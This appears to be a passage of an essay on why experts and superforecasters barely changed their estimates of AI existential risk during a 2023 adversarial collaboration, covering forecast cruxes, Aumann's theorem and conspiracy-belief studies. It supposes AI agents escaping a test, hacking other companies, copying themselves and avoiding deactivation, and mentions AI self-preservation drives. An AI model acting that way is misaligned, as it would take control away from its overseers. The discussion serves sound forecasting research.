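A dramatic incident would not settle the question by itself either. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, many people would find it frightening, and it would be evidence that the agent could get hold of resources. But it would not show whether the agent could keep itself running once its owners noticed, and the question requires METR or a similar body to conclude that it could do all three things.

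The requirement about deactivation is the hardest to interpret. A system that rented computers from several companies and started a new copy whenever somebody deleted one might count as avoiding deactivation, but a stricter reader might want it to survive a determined search by police and governments. An evaluator could test for the first ability in a controlled setting, but could hardly test for the second without releasing the system. Two people could therefore look at the same findings in 2030 and disagree about whether the event had happened.

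They could also agree that it had happened and draw different conclusions. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may expect most positive results on such questions to be innocuous and to meet the criteria only technically. The median skeptic said a positive answer would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 1%, but they might raise it less if the actual finding looked like a contrived laboratory exercise.

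Most of the AI progress that surprised forecasters in 2025 and 2026 was of a kind that the 2023 participants had said would not change their estimates much. For example, the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance of catastrophe if AI solved one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group would have become slightly less worried if AI solved one. A skeptic who kept the same estimate after AI won gold at the mathematical Olympiad would therefore have been consistent. The skeptics had asked to see AI systems seeking power or doing harm, and high scores in mathematics are not evidence of either.

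More conditional forecasts that make such tests possible are now on record. In August 2025 METR (2025) described a pilot survey, run with the institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters forecast how much AI progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. If any of those conditions come about, the organisers can compare these forecasts with answers from a second round.

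The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, surveyed again in 2030, will put the risk from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. In 2023, the median skeptic thought there was a 5% chance of this. Since the question doesn't depend on an outside event, the institute could ask those superforecasters for their risk estimates every year until 2030, which would show whether the estimates were rising along with their opinion of AI's importance.

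## Why beliefs moved so little

Over eight weeks of debate in 2023, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk from AI rose by 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but several of its members attributed their changes to the news. Researchers, participants and readers have suggested six main reasons why argument moved people so little, in that project and elsewhere. More than one could be true of the same person, but each predicts something different about who should move and when, so the exercises can provide evidence for or against it.

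### Too little time or understanding

If people disagree because they haven't taken in the other side's case, they should move once they have, and newcomers should move most. A survey of AI experts gives this idea some support. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, most of whom had written papers for a leading conference, and received 111 answers. Nearly all the respondents knew basic machine learning, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. For the alignment problem itself, the figure was 33%. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which contradicts the detailed results.)

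The respondents least worried about AI risk were also the least familiar with the arguments about it. They tended to see AI as a tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved, while the most worried expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Field thinks this unfamiliarity influences how experts judge the risk.

It is unclear from the survey whether knowing these terms made respondents worry or whether worry led them to learn the terms. People who worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, who need to know these terms for their work. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, so a skeptic could argue that this ignorance might explain their worry, if ignorance of the safety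 terms explains why others are calm.

The 2023 collaboration tested this explanation more directly. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and could explain instrumental convergence, yet their estimates hardly changed. The Harvard audience fits the explanation better, since people who had heard little about AI risk changed their views much more than those who had heard a lot. Perhaps learning the arguments changes people's estimates at first but then has little further effect. Most participants in the long exercises would already have been past that point.

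Defenders of this explanation reply that a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach, and wonder whether people would converge if they worked together for longer and in person. That may be right, but the same reply could be made after any failure. A superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament made roughly this complaint in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. Critics of the tournament had asked for more time and better experts, the institute had provided both, and the skeptics still had not changed their minds. The explanation would be easier to test if its defenders said beforehand how many hours should be enough.

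### Different expectations about the next few years

If two people disagree about the risk only because they expect different events, their estimates should converge when both assume that a particular event has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues could check this because, for each proposed crux, participants had estimated the risk assuming it came true. The researchers then calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change the gap between two people's forecasts, for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

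The METR question about AI systems that copy themselves and avoid being shut down was the best for closing the gap. The median pair for this question was the skeptic Blake and a concerned participant, Yael, whose risk estimates are in the table.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

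Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap after the answer is known is therefore

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

This is about one point less than the present gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.)

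The gap shrinks on average only because evaluators will probably not find these abilities, which would make Yael less worried. If they do find them, Yael will worry more and Blake's estimate will hardly change, so the gap will widen. Blake is less responsive than the median skeptic, but even the median skeptic would rise only to 1%, leaving most of the gap in place.

Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried and four would not change their estimates. Each camp had people on both sides. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Participants who agreed that such growth would happen could therefore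 still disagree about the danger.

The two camps in 2023 already largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century. In contrast, much of the dispute between the *AI 2027* team and Kapoor and Narayanan depends on whether strong AGI is coming soon.

The 2023 test may have underestimated this explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, so they don't know how far people would move after several surprises. Somebody may also find a better question. The answers were unstable, too. One question was whether AI would kill people in two separate incidents of increasing size by 2030. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, they treated it as one of the most alarming possibilities on the list. When they spent about an hour, the median participant said such incidents would *lower* their estimate of the risk to 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6%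 to 90%. Since the 5% figure depends on answers like these, the real effect could be much larger or smaller.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that many of the disagreements in the project came from beliefs about things other than AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. Concerned participants tended to start from what has happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

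If starting points are the cause, news that both sides interpret the same way should shift both estimates and leave them about as far apart. The two sides should also disagree about what counts as evidence, and one of the 2023 questions suggests that they did. The question was whether, by 2030, researchers would have a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. The median participant in each camp thought there was a 5% chance of this. If it happened, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic's would not change. This may be partly because the skeptics distrusted the panel that would decide whether the solution counted, since the concerned side was to choose it.

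The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics preferred base rates (how often similar things have happened before). One reader of the institute's summary thought this difference might follow from the positions themselves, rather than from any special fondness for long arguments among the concerned. Nobody has ever built AGI, a supply chain that runs without people, or a technology able to kill everyone. A skeptic can simply point to this record, but anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain how the break would happen, which usually takes several steps.

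The superforecaster who had complained about the demand for more time accepted this as a probable explanation, but not as a defence. The superforecaster argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that forecasters get no credit for defending the harder position well. If careful people with no obvious bias spend many hours on an argument and find it much weaker than its supporters do, the supporters should trust it less. Another reader replied that the superforecasters had earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good on such questions.

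The distinction between base rates and long arguments is also not clear-cut. The superforecaster was moved most by the short argument that if we create agents more powerful than ourselves, they may end up in charge. He saw this as a kind of base rate drawn from the history of empires, though a weak one because people would design the new agents. The concerned participants' argument from extinct species is also a base rate. Much of the dispute is therefore about which past events AI most resembles.

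The skeptics also probably weren't applying one general belief in slow change, since they thought AI would very probably overtake people at most cognitive work this century. No one has checked whether the concerned participants trust long arguments about other subjects. One reader pointed out that if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. Rosenberg and colleagues want to see whether the difference persists in other debates and is related to forecasting accuracy.

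### What Aumann's theorem requires

Aumann's agreement theorem gives conditions under which people with different information should agree. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and it is common knowledge that one gives an event probability p and the other gives it probability q, then p = q.

For example, suppose Anna and Ben both start out 50% confident that a bridge is unsafe. Anna reads an inspection report that is four times as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe, so she moves to 80%. Ben sees an unrelated test result that is half as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe, so he moves to 33%. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because each knows where the other started. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply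 the original 1-to-1 odds by 4 × 0.5 = 2, so both move to 67% without seeing each other's documents.

Agreement can take longer than this, since one probability may not reveal everything a person knows. But if two people keep announcing their revised probabilities until these are common knowledge, the probabilities must match. Merely knowing each other's probabilities is not enough. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which two people do and still disagree, because one of them doesn't know that the other knows. It describes common knowledge of beliefs as a strong assumption.

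Now suppose that Anna starts at 50%, Ben starts at 1%, and neither has any evidence about this bridge. When they share their figures, Ben learns only that Anna is more pessimistic about bridges than he is. Neither has a reason to change their estimate, even if they repeat the figures.

Scholars have long disputed whether reasonable people can differ like this. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that two reasonable people with the same evidence could have different degrees of confidence in a claim. Aumann generally supported the assumption of a common prior but accepted that it does not follow from Bayesian reasoning alone. *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that people with a common prior would have to agree on the probability of every possible way of weighing evidence. The skeptics and the concerned participants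 disagreed about how to weigh evidence when they considered a theoretical solution to alignment.

The 2023 participants discussed one another's forecasts for eight weeks, so they probably came close to common knowledge of what everyone believed. If so, Aumann's agreement theorem leaves two main explanations for their continued disagreement. Either they had different priors, or they did not fully trust one another to reason well. Trust matters because the version of the theorem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also requires common knowledge that everyone is rational. Rosenberg and colleagues think both explanations were true.

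"Different priors" is partly a label for the disagreement, because it doesn't explain why people hold different assumptions about how fast the world changes. If those assumptions come from experience, people could in principle share the experience and move closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know where the difference came from, but they suggest AI knowledge, professional training, personality and social incentives as possible sources.

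### Trusted peers and motivated reasoning

If people rely on their own group's judgement, they should respond to a change of mind by someone they trust and ignore the same change in an opponent. The 2023 participants expected to respond this way. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative each question would be to a participant, as a share of what they would learn from an oracle who knew whether AI would cause the catastrophe. The question most informative to skeptics, about superforecasters' estimates in 2030, had a median score of 1.15% among skeptics and 0.43% among the concerned group.

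The concerned participants gave weight to different people's opinions than the skeptics did. One of their most informative questions was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%. The answer would not change the median skeptic's estimate. The skeptic Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they could not convince Gus now, their later changes of mind might not matter either. Of all the questions resolving by 2030, this one was expected to push the camps furthest apart, widening the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

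Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign that important evidence had appeared, and doubt that they would simply copy their friends. This is a sensible way to use other people's judgement, but it means that each camp learns of new evidence partly through its own experts, which puts a persuasive opponent at a disadvantage.

Motivated reasoning is another possible explanation. The superforecaster who commented on the summary thought that people who work on AI safety had more to lose by changing their minds. If they are right about the risk, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster gives up little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But if this were the explanation, we would expect the concerned participants to defend their high estimates, and several of them lowered theirs.

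Skeptics may have had motives of their own, such as pride in not falling for dramatic stories. Nobody measured this in the exercises, and the evidence on personality is thin. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants would be more open to new experiences. Neither explains why the skeptics' estimates stayed low.

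### Adversarial collaborations on other subjects

Small changes in belief may not be unique to disputes about AI. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. Based on the reported percentages, about 10 said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 7 said that nobody's had, and 12 gave complicated answers.

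Those who gave complicated answers often said that each theory held in some conditions and not in others. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Some objected to the question, saying that science is about theories and evidence, not what scientists happen to believe.

Scholars who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five thought their opponent should have moved further. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent more. If any project's results did favour one side, the people on the other side either did not take part in the survey or did not see it that way.

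Everyone who replied to the survey by Isch and colleagues came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it. Isch and colleagues also contacted people from a collaboration that had broken down, whose members published separate papers, but none of them replied. Scholars whose theories had done badly may have been less willing to reply, or to start such a project at all. The survey also relied on people's memories of how their views had changed, sometimes many years later, with no record of what they had believed beforehand.

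Three of the respondents had been arbiters, the neutral members who settle disputes between the two sides. One, who had overseen several collaborations, had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but did not think the results had warranted it, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. This is some evidence that participants were not simply being stubborn. The arbiter had no theory to defend, although arbiters presumably like to think well of the projects they run.

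The comparison with AI is useful mainly because these scholars could run experiments on the question that divided them, while the 2023 participants could not. If even these scholars rarely abandoned a position, we should expect people who could only exchange arguments about an event decades away to change their beliefs less.

### Choosing people with extreme and settled views

Organisers need people who disagree, so they choose people with strong opinions, who are probably harder to persuade than most. If this explains the small changes, people who weren't selected for their views should change more. The newcomers at Harvard changed their views a good deal, as did Liam Robins on *Doom Debates*, though both heard mostly from one side.

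Readers of the institute's summary argued about how much selection mattered in 2023. One objected that superforecasters whom the organisers had picked for their low estimates were a poor stand-in for smart people in general. The superforecaster who had complained about the demand for more time replied that the 2022 tournament had not selected its superforecasters for skepticism, and that they had barely changed their estimates either. He inferred that the less skeptical ones would also have kept their views if the institute had invited them back for the longer debate. One of the two domain experts in the skeptical camp said that selection guaranteed the skeptics would start low, but that their estimates could still have risen by a few points if closer study had exposed flaws in their early thinking.

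Neither exercise gave people without settled views a long, focused exposure to both sides, so they cannot show how far such people would move.

Selection could explain why an exercise had little effect on the people who took part, but not why they disagreed in the first place. That would still require one of the other explanations, such as different starting points.

### No new evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have changed their beliefs so little because discussions and online comments gave people with different priors little new evidence about the future of AI. If so, small updates could be the correct response.

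The mathematics of forecasting supports this for the skeptics. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If they expected their estimate to go up on average, they should raise it now. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to reaching 1% or more, because

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0% = 0.1%

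and any higher chance would push the average above 0.1%. If eleven skeptics like this all judged their own uncertainty correctly, we would expect only about one of them, at most, to end up at 1% or above. Seeing almost no movement in the group is therefore unsurprising, whether or not the arguments they heard were any good. A concerned participant at 25% has more room, since they might think it equally likely that they will end up at 10% or at 40%.

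Small updates may be a consistent and reasonable response to weak evidence, but they can still leave a forecaster badly mistaken. Estimates of 0.12% and 20% for the same risk cannot both be good, and at least one of the two forecasters will need to move a long way if decisive evidence ever arrives.

The changes that did occur mostly fit this explanation, since several concerned participants credited the news and the biosecurity forecasters moved after a laboratory trial. But it does not easily account for the Harvard talk, where nobody presented new experimental results. Perhaps arguments act like new evidence for people who have not heard them before.

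### What changes conspiracy beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a short conversation can change even firm beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues recruited 955 people online. About half described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the others described another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round conversation with the language model GPT-4o, which was instructed to use facts and evidence to reduce that confidence.

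Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. The reported percentages imply that confidence in both started at about 85. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, which is only a rough comparison, the fall for conspiracy theories is about 0.63 in log-odds, more than twice the change in the concerned group's median in 2023. An earlier experiment described by Boissin and colleagues found that such changes last.

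Boissin and colleagues randomly told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, whom many took to be human. Neither the label nor instructing the model to sound more human made a significant difference. They conclude that the effect comes from the facts the model presents and not from how people see the messenger. This counts somewhat against the idea that identity decides who can persuade us, but the expert was anonymous, not a known member of an opposing camp.

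The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. All the participants talked to a model that was trying to change their mind, so there was no control group to show how much ratings would have drifted anyway. The researchers also excluded people whose initial confidence was below 50, and some of those who remained had probably given an unusually high rating that day. Still, a momentary wish to please would not easily explain a lasting change.

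One plausible reason that beliefs about conspiracy theories moved more than beliefs about AI risk is that they involve checkable facts. Someone who thinks a past event was a plot usually has particular reasons, such as a claim about a document or a photograph, and the model can answer with records that bear on that claim. No such records exist for a catastrophe that might happen by 2100. The better exchanges in the 2022 tournament also depended on facts that participants had overlooked.

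But facts cannot explain the whole difference, because pseudoscientific beliefs also conflict with a large body of evidence and moved only half as much. Boissin and colleagues did not test a model that argued without facts, so they inferred that facts were important mainly from finding that the label and the tone did not matter. The conversations also resembled the Harvard talk more than the 2023 debates, because only one side was trying to persuade. The participants were members of the public who may never have heard a detailed reply to their belief, whereas the people in the AI debates had heard many.

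In the spring of 2023, the concerned participants also had no real demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour, the evidence that the skeptics had asked to see and that was most likely to persuade them.
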